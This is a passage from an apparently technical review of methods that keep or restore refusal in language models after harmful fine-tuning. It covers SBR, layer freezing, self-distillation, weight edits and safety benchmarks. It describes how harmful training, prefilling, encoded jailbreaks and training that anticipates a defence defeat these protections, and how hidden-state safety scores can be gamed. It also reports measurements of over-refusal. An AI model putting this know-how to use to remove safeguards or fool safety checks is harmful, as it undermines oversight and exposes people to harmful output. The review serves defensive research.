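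Lee and colleagues froze all of those layers and repeated the harmful training, but the models then refused at most 4% of harmful prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the depth at which the original states restored refusal moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Freezing keeps a layer's weights unchanged for every input, which is a much stronger restriction than holding one token of a few prompts in place, but training the remaining layers was enough to undo refusal. In four of the six models, refusal fell to 13% or less even when only the last one or two layers could change, so the 55.9% at layer 30 is unsurprising.

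Freezing helped when there was little harmful data. It preserved refusal in Llama-3.1-8B after training on ten harmful examples, but not after 25. When 5% of a mixed dataset was harmful, the model refused 74% to 92% of harmful prompts, but at 15% it refused only 8% to 14%. A defence like this can protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but not a service whose customers can choose how much harmful data to include.

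In the same experiments, restoring the full hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B brought refusal back, but restoring only the state's component along the original refusal direction recovered little. Refusal in this model evidently depends on more than a single direction, at least after harmful fine-tuning. In OLMo-2-13B, however, a one-dimensional summary of the difference could work as well as the full state.

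SafeReAct seems to contradict the layer results. In the Llama model, Li and colleagues matched layers 5 to 30 and left the last two unmatched, yet nearly all harmful answers disappeared. The training data probably explains the difference. SafeReAct trains on harmful prompts without answers and on ordinary worked problems, so once the matched layers lead towards refusal, nothing in the loss rewards later layers for turning it back into compliance. In the SBR experiments, one training example in ten rewards this. SafeReAct also matches six layers at once.

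The displacement compensation that Zhu and colleagues reported under harmless reasoning training falls between these two cases. Their data contained no harmful answers, but learning to reason still rewarded changes that weakened refusal. Intermediate layers may therefore be well suited to restoring a model's refusal but poorly suited to keeping it from being weakened.

### One token and the rest of the answer

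The case for the final layer rests on the formula for token scores. If the output vectors $w_t$ stay fixed and training moves the final hidden state by $\Delta h$, the gap between the scores of two tokens $a$ and $b$ changes by

$$\big|(w_a - w_b)^\top \Delta h\big| \;\le\; \lVert w_a - w_b \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert .$$

If the two tokens' output vectors are 1 apart and the state moves by 0.1, the relative odds of the tokens can change by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11. A refusing first word that was 50 times as likely as a complying one would still be at least 45 times as likely. A penalty on an intermediate layer does not limit the odds this way, because the layers after it can change.

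But the guarantee covers only the first token, and only on the anchor prompts. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Each factor depends on a different final hidden state, and SBR holds only the first in place. If a model opened with a refusal 99% of the time but went on to help after a fifth of those openings, about 20% of its answers would still be harmful.

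This rarely happened in Lu and colleagues' tests. Their harmful response rates are based on the model's answers, not just the first word, so the low rates are evidence that refusals tend to continue once begun. But the tests used direct requests and one source of harmful training data, and the formula gives no reason to expect the same result elsewhere. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* similarly distinguishes preserving the initial response from supervising the complete refusal. It treats these as complementary aims and lists SBR as a method that does not supervise the full refusal.

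*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that constraining the probabilities of the first tokens is not enough alone, because a method of this kind remained vulnerable to harmful examples. SBR's results look better than that. Its advantage over DeepAlign more likely comes from which prompts it constrains and how strongly than from its use of hidden states instead of probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B has far more tokens in its vocabulary than entries in its hidden state, so fixing all the first-token probabilities would in practice also fix the final hidden state. Testing a version of SBR that matched probabilities on the same eight prompts would show whether using hidden states makes a difference.

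Reasoning models are a harder case for SBR. Their first token often just opens the reasoning, whatever the request, so keeping its probability fixed is a poor guide to whether the model will eventually refuse. Lu and colleagues tested three chat models and no reasoning models. A developer could perhaps place the anchor at the end of the reasoning instead, but the reasoning text changes during training, so the stored state would come from text the model no longer writes.

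### Prompts that get around refusal

SBR defends against training meant to defeat refusal. Lu and colleagues state that it does not directly address jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged. Prefilling is a particular concern because it bypasses the one token that SBR protects. There are no published results for SBR against prefilling.

Good early results against such prompts may not last. In later tests, circuit breakers were much weaker than first reported (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*; Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*).

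Defences against harmful training can fail in the same way. Lee and colleagues tested a repair that removes the two largest components of the weight change made by fine-tuning. After short training runs, the repair restored refusal to between 76% and 100% in four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, longer training made the repair considerably less effective, and training designed with the repair in mind defeated it completely. Lu and colleagues varied the amount of harmful data and the length of training but did not test data chosen by someone who knew how SBR works.

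### Harmless requests and explicit refusals

Lu and colleagues report the harmful response rate and task performance but do not test for over-refusal. None of their four tasks was designed to include harmless requests that sound dangerous. On general instructions, the SBR model did slightly better than the ordinarily fine-tuned one, with a win rate of 45.8% against 43.9% on 105 prompts, so it can't have been refusing ordinary requests on a large scale. Over-refusal might also stay near its original level because the target is the original model's own state, not an exaggerated refusal. But if one anchor also affects nearby prompts, the harmless ones most likely to be affected are questions about weapons or drugs.

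Some anchors may also fail to preserve refusal. Lu and colleagues drew them at random from a pool of 24 questions, most of them plainly harmful. One is about the easiest way to put a horse out of its misery, which a vet could reasonably answer. If the safe model answers it too, the stored state preserves an answer instead of a refusal. A developer can avoid this by keeping only prompts that the safe model refuses.

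A low harmful response rate doesn't show that a model refuses. When Lee and colleagues froze layers in their six models, the share of answers that a safety classifier rated safe but that contained no recognisable refusal rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* that combining Vaccine with Booster produced the least harmful content, but Booster alone kept the most explicit refusals. Their result is only suggestive because they used ten test prompts and one run per setting. For SBR, counting explicit refusals alongside the harmful response rate would show whether the anchor preserves refusal or only keeps the content safe.

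### Who runs the training

SBR works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning includes its penalty. Lu and colleagues consider a company that fine-tunes its own model on data that customers upload. The company doesn't need to inspect the data, and customers can't switch the penalty off. Such services are common, but this setting excludes models with open weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it without the penalty, and SBR leaves nothing in the released weights to resist that training.

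Other defences try to build resistance into the weights before release, but so far they have not held up well. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six of them, including Vaccine and Booster, to four open-weight models, and trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model became more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongReject's scale from 0 to 1.

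On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. At the same rate, Llama 2 defended with Vaccine went from 0.013 to 0.393, while its general-ability score rose. The clearest exception was VAA, a defence that gives extra weight to the safety examples a model handles worst. On one model, Zephyr, the score with VAA never exceeded 0.069, but the defended version's general ability was already much lower before the attack, at 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended version.

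Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting once and used a single harmful dataset, so small differences between the defences mean little. The overall pattern is clear, and they attribute it to the attacker acting last. The developer must choose a defence before release, and whoever holds the weights can then keep training for as long as they like. In a hosted service, the company sets the number of training steps and can apply SBR's penalty at every step. SBR's largest published test in that setting used 300 harmful examples among 1,000, far fewer than the 9,000 in these attacks.

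## Measuring refusal, over-refusal and capability retention

A good repair makes a model refuse harmful requests, still answer harmless ones, and do its task as well as before. Few of the studies described so far measure all three, and the prompts, judges and models differ between studies. A method with the best score in one paper might therefore do worse than other methods on another paper's tests.

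### What a harmful response rate counts

The usual safety test sends a model a fixed list of harmful requests and classifies the answers. SafeTune, Seth and colleagues' software library of repair methods and tests, uses seven lists of 200 to 1,290 prompts. It checks AdvBench answers for a stock refusal phrase at the start, but judges HarmBench answers with a language model trained to recognise harmful ones. An answer that gives no harmful help but doesn't start with a phrase like "I cannot" therefore fails the AdvBench test and passes the HarmBench one. This may partly explain why the medically tuned Llama-3.1-8B in Seth and colleagues' study refused far more HarmBench prompts than AdvBench ones.

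Language models used as judges also make mistakes. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried a judge that labeled 61% to 70% of the answers to ordinary harmless requests as successful jailbreaks, so they measured refusals instead.

Results can differ between papers even when they use much the same judge. Before any repair, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 68.4% of HarmBench prompts in *ThinkSafe* and to 83.2% in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), although both papers used Llama Guard. One known difference is that Fu and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, while *ThinkSafe* sampled answers at random. The 15-point gap is larger than many of the differences between repair methods.

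The average success rate per attempt can also understate how often an attacker succeeds after several attempts. Fu and colleagues tested a repaired Qwen3-8B on 159 harmful requests, combining each with many jailbreak templates written by people. Only 0.7% of the attempts succeeded, but an attacker who tried every template would have gotten a harmful answer to 61.6% of the requests.

### Why a model that refuses everything looks safe

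A model that refused every request would have a perfect harmful response rate. Zhang and colleagues found a case close to this in a common kind of jailbreak test, which disguises harmful requests by encoding them. They replaced letters with similar-looking characters and put the result in a template that announces the encoding. Unlike most such tests, theirs did the same to harmless requests. They used 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. The table gives the share of prompts each model refused.

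| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

A test with only encoded harmful prompts would rank Llama first. But Llama refused just as many of the encoded harmless prompts, so it no longer distinguished between them. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the harm gap,

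$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}},$$

where each $r$ is a refusal rate. Llama's gap fell from 0.82 in plain text to 0 under the encoding. Qwen kept a gap of 0.61, although it refused slightly fewer of the harmful prompts.

Encoding doesn't always have this effect. When Zhang and colleagues used bold mathematical letters instead, Llama refused 59% of the harmful prompts and 41% of the harmless ones. Mistral refused everything in that format because it couldn't read the letters. In two of the four models, the template caused most of the damage under the first encoding, and it had a similar effect around ordinary text.

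Testing only harmful prompts can also hide an improvement. Zhang and colleagues followed one model through three stages of a published training recipe. Its harm gap on encoded prompts rose from 0.20 to 0.46, while its refusal rate on the harmful ones fell from 99% to 94%. Someone who saw only those refusal rates might conclude that training had made the model slightly less safe.

Combining harmful response rates with an over-refusal rate is useful only if the weights are sensible. *ThinkSafe* reports a safety average of three harmful response rates and one over-refusal rate, where lower is better. A model that refused everything would score 0% on the first three and 100% on the last, for an average of 25%. That is better than the 29.7% scored by the best version of Qwen3-0.6B in the paper's main comparison.

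### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Researchers measure over-refusal with XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts, and with the larger OR-Bench. SafeTune uses 1,320 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, along with 655 harmful ones that count towards the ordinary refusal score.

A low refusal rate on XSTest doesn't rule out over-refusal on other prompts. Fu and colleagues trained five models with the method from *ThinkSafe* and tested them on XSTest and on the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. The models refused 1% to 5% of the XSTest prompts but 8% to 27% of the WildJailbreak prompts. With Fu and colleagues' own method, the ranges were 0% to 5% and 8% to 21%. SafeReAct's low over-refusal rates come from XSTest alone, so a broader test might well find more over-refusal.

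A repair might also affect harmless prompts whose hidden states resemble those of harmful ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plotted the last-token hidden states of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous formed distinguishable groups at layer 13 but overlapped more and more in deeper layers. A penalty that holds the hidden states of harmful prompts in place near the output, as SBR's does, could therefore also act on some harmless prompts. However, such plots compress thousands of dimensions into a few, so groups that overlap in the plot may still be separate in the full space.

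### Ability tests and the role of chance

Most of the studies test ability with the same few benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA and AIME. MATH-500 uses competition problems, which are harder than those in GSM8K. GPQA's questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. None of these benchmarks shows whether a repaired medical or financial model kept the skill its developer trained it for.

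If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The true score usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. The table gives this range for scores similar to those in these studies. GPQA appears twice because some researchers use the full set and others use a harder subset.

| Test | Questions | Example score | Standard error |
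|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 88% | 0.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 81% | 1.8 points |
| GPQA, full set | 448 | 30% | 2.2 points |
| GPQA, hard subset | 198 | 30% | 3.3 points |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 40% | 8.9 points |

The difference between two models' scores includes the uncertainty in both. For two independent scores near 30% on the full GPQA set, the difference has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the 3.8-point loss under the Safety-Direction Penalty could be due to chance. Comparing the models question by question can detect smaller differences, but readers can do this only if the researchers publish the individual answers.

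The formula fails when a model gives no harmful answers at all, because it then gives a standard error of zero. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be if a clean result still had a 5% chance. With 100 prompts,

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.03.$$

SafeReAct scored 0 out of 100 with several models on JailbreakBench, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A score of 0 on AdvBench's 520 prompts would lower that limit to about 0.6%.

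One of SafeTune's case studies shows how a small test can mislead. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions and report that its refusals of requests for discriminatory lending collapsed from 8.3% to zero. All the percentages in that test fit a set of 24 prompts, so the drop amounts to two prompts. It is harder to attribute to chance the rise in answers that justified a decision by attributes such as sex or religion, which went from 66.7% to 95.8%, or from 16 answers to 23. Refusals on a general set of harmful prompts fell by only four percentage points, so a general test would have largely missed the problem.

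These calculations cover only the choice of prompts, not the variation between training runs.

### The safety tax

Safety training can itself reduce a model's ability. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this loss in *Safety Tax*, using s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from one of Alibaba's Qwen chat models. To make it safer, they fine-tuned all its weights for five passes over 1,000 examples. The examples came either from SafeChain, which has long reasoning, or from their own dataset, DirectRefusal, which puts a short, fixed thought before each refusal. The first column gives the share of harmful answers on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts.

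| Version | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| Reasoning model | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| With SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |
| With DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |

Reasoning training raised the harmful response rate from 16.7% to 60.4%. SafeChain then lowered average accuracy by 7.09 points, and DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.91. The DirectRefusal loss is far too large to be due to chance, and it left the model less capable than before its reasoning training. The SafeChain loss is less certain because AIME makes up a third of the average, and three AIME problems account for nearly half of the 7.09 points.

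Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable, but their other results don't fit this well. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of another reasoning model, LIMO32B, by 8.1 points, and the model's harmful response rate rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model lost only one point on GPQA, and its harmful response rate fell from 50.7% to 42.1%.

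*ThinkSafe* tested DirectRefusal on seven smaller models and found a much smaller loss of capability. Average reasoning accuracy changed by between −4.7 and +1.9 points. These runs used LoRA instead of changing all the weights, which may explain much of the difference. However, the models refused between 8% and 84% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so a method can preserve maths ability and still make a model much less useful.

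The low harmful response rate with DirectRefusal may also partly reflect over-refusal. Huang and colleagues give a request for the Spanish version of an English swear word as an example of a harmful question that the model should refuse, but many people would consider it reasonable.

### Training on the model's own text

Newer methods reduce the capability lost to safety training by having a model write its own safety examples. *ThinkSafe* adds an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. Llama Guard removes the unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest without the instruction. It also trains on its ordinary answers to harmless prompts, which helps it stay useful.

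The table compares this with training on examples from larger models. Each cell gives the average harmful response rate on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, then over-refusal on XSTest, then average accuracy on four reasoning tests. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 selected examples, and SafeKey adds another training signal to the same data.

| Training | DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B | Qwen3-8B |
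|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0%, 0.4%, 67.7% | 26.0%, 0.4%, 76.1% |
| DirectRefusal | 21.9%, 50.0%, 62.9% | 18.1%, 37.6%, 78.0% |
| SafeChain | 44.4%, 1.6%, 64.1% | 38.9%, 1.2%, 78.7% |
| STAR-1 | 14.1%, 12.0%, 64.5% | 18.3%, 6.8%, 78.6% |
| SafeKey | 25.1%, 8.0%, 62.9% | 20.2%, 8.8%, 78.9% |
| *ThinkSafe* | 24.9%, 1.6%, 67.6% | 5.6%, 1.2%, 78.4% |

On Qwen3-8B, the self-written data did best by a wide margin, and no method reduced reasoning accuracy. On the Llama model, STAR-1 left fewer harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by about three points and caused more over-refusal. The results may favour *ThinkSafe* somewhat, since Llama Guard both filtered its training data and scored answers for harmfulness. The instruction to refuse was essential, because Qwen3-8B didn't become safer when trained on answers written without it.

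Fu and colleagues argue that fixed examples are still a problem, even if the model wrote them. Training gives every word of an example equal weight, although the choice between refusing and complying mostly happens in the first few. Their method, on-policy self-distillation, has the model answer a prompt $q$ and then compares its probabilities for each next token with those of a frozen copy. The copy sees the same text plus a safety instruction $c$. In its simplest form, the loss for an answer $y$ is

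$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot \mid c, q, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\Big),$$

where KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the copy gives "I" a probability of 0.9 as the first word and the model gives it 0.1, the loss is large at that position. Where the two agree, it is close to zero.

On-policy self-distillation is close to SafeReAct, which also trains a model towards a copy that is given a safety reminder. But it matches output probabilities instead of hidden states, and does so throughout the answer, which may be why it works so well against prefilling. On DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B, it reduced the success rate of prefilling from 26.6% to 0.4%, compared with 8.2% for the method from *ThinkSafe*.

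Averaged over five models, on-policy self-distillation had a harmful-answer rate 4.7 points lower than *ThinkSafe* and scored 3.0 points higher on ability tests. However, the PAIR attack succeeded more often against it in three of the five models. *ThinkSafe* reports that a version of on-policy self-distillation took 37.2 hours to train on Qwen3-0.6B, while the *ThinkSafe* method took about 3 hours, including data generation, and reached a similar safety average. Fu and colleagues chose their safety instruction more carefully, by searching for the one that most often turned the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones.

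### Weight edits and separate safety networks

Some repairs need no training on the damaged model. Task arithmetic takes the difference in weights between a model with extra safety training and the same model without it, and adds a multiple of that difference to the damaged model:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{safer}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

The edit takes seconds, but the result depends heavily on $\alpha$. In another of Seth and colleagues' case studies, medical fine-tuning lowered a Llama model's refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. Task arithmetic with $\alpha = 0.2$ raised the rate to 72.0% and left accuracy on medical questions almost unchanged. At full strength, the refusal rate fell to 13.5% and medical accuracy fell to 20.7%, which is worse than random guessing on a four-choice test. SafeMERGE, which blends weights only in selected layers, also reached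 72.0% on HarmBench and preserved slightly more medical accuracy.

A different edit uses the refusal direction of the earlier model. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, change a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \Pi W,$$

where $r$ is the refusal direction and $\Pi$ keeps only the output directions most active on harmful prompts. If the layer's original output is $h$, the edit adds $\alpha\,(r^\top \Pi h)\,r$ to it. It therefore strengthens a refusal signal that is already present and does nothing if there is none.

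The SPECTRA method made five fine-tuned models harder to jailbreak. The success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string to the prompt, fell from 31% to 6% on a medical Llama 2 and from 66% to 1% on a financial Gemma 2. Results on the 100 plain harmful prompts were less informative because three of the five models refused all of them before the repair.

Chhabra and colleagues also measured how often models refused 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. SPECTRA changed the refusal rate by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, while SafeMERGE raised it by 15 points on average. Few Alpaca instructions sound dangerous, so this is an easy test of over-refusal. SPECTRA could still cause over-refusal on harder prompts, and the increase under SafeMERGE is serious.

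A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate safety network. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless from the model's hidden states. Prompts classified as harmful get a refusal, and the original model answers the rest. A second network generates the safety network's weights from the model's average hidden states on a few sample prompts, so developers don't have to train a new safety network for every fine-tuned model.

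Harmful response rates fell from 19–31% to below 1% on fine-tuned models that HyperSafe's generator had not seen, and task accuracy stayed within one point of its original level on average. Because the model's own weights don't change, anyone who can run it without the added network can get the unsafe answers back, so HyperSafe suits hosted services better than models that people download.

### Comparing repairs under one protocol

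SafeTune lets researchers test different repairs on the same damaged models with the same prompts and judges. The table shows the best result for each type of repair, measured as the average refusal rate over SafeTune's seven lists of harmful prompts. The weight edit is task arithmetic. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning while removing changes that conflict with safety, and NPO trains the damaged model to make harmful answers less likely.

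| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic was enough when the damage was mild. With more damage, the two methods that involve training, SafeGrad and NPO, restored more refusals, but SafeGrad needs the original fine-tuning data and NPO needs examples of harmful answers. Seven other methods that modify fine-tuning did little better than ordinary training and stayed at or below a 22% refusal rate when Seth and colleagues tried them on other model families.

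Nine of the 12 repaired models refuse more harmful prompts than the original did, which could reflect either improved safety or excessive refusal. SafeTune includes OR-Bench's harmless prompts to distinguish the two, but Seth and colleagues report no over-refusal rates for these repairs. They measured capability in two of the settings, where SafeGrad raised the fine-tuned models' scores by 8.9 points on GSM8K and 10.1 points on legal questions. SCRUB, another method in the library, reduced the GSM8K score to zero.

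None of the published comparisons scores a method that matches hidden states to a reference. SafeTune's catalogue lists SafeReAct as a training-free weight edit, although SafeReAct trains for 300 steps. Testing SafeReAct on these four damaged models, with OR-Bench included, would fill the largest gap in the evidence on how it compares with other methods.

### Scoring safety by hidden-state similarity

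Generating and judging thousands of answers takes time, so some researchers estimate safety from hidden states instead. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, extract a refusal direction at each layer of a safe reference model. They then run a modified version of that model on 11 harmful prompts and 11 jailbreaks, and average the cosines between its last-token hidden states and those directions over a chosen range of layers. The fall in this average relative to the reference, after scaling for the model family, is a number $d$. The Refusal Alignment Score is

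$$\mathrm{RAS} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{5(d - 0.75)}}.$$

The reference has $d = 0$ and scores 97.7 regardless of how safe its answers are. A model with $d = 1$ scores 22.3.

On 18 models not used to set the scale, the score had a correlation of 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that drew no harmful answer, and it put 83% of model pairs in the right order. This is good enough to help a developer decide which of many fine-tuned versions to test first, but there were large exceptions. Two of the Llama models used to set the scale had similar average cosines on direct harmful prompts, 0.064 and 0.074, but the first answered 93.9% of harmful requests and the second answered 28.1%.

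The score is much less trustworthy for a model repaired by matching hidden states. The 18 test models had changed for other reasons, and in such models refusal tends to fall when similarity falls. Training with a matching loss raises similarity directly. If it made a model's hidden states equal to the reference's at the layers and tokens used to compute RAS, the model would score 97.7 even if later layers or later tokens led to a harmful answer. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, holding hidden states close to the safe model's did not stop the model from answering harmful requests. Huang and colleagues also caution that their test models do not establish how reliable the score is under deliberate evasion.

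Similarity to earlier safe hidden states is more informative when training did not target it. SafeHold trains a model's outputs, so the fact that its harmfulness directions rotated less is evidence that changing the outputs also affected the hidden states. After hidden-state matching, the same comparison would mostly confirm that training had reduced the matching loss. A developer could still compare layers, tokens and prompts that the loss left out, but would need to read the model's answers to know whether it refuses.
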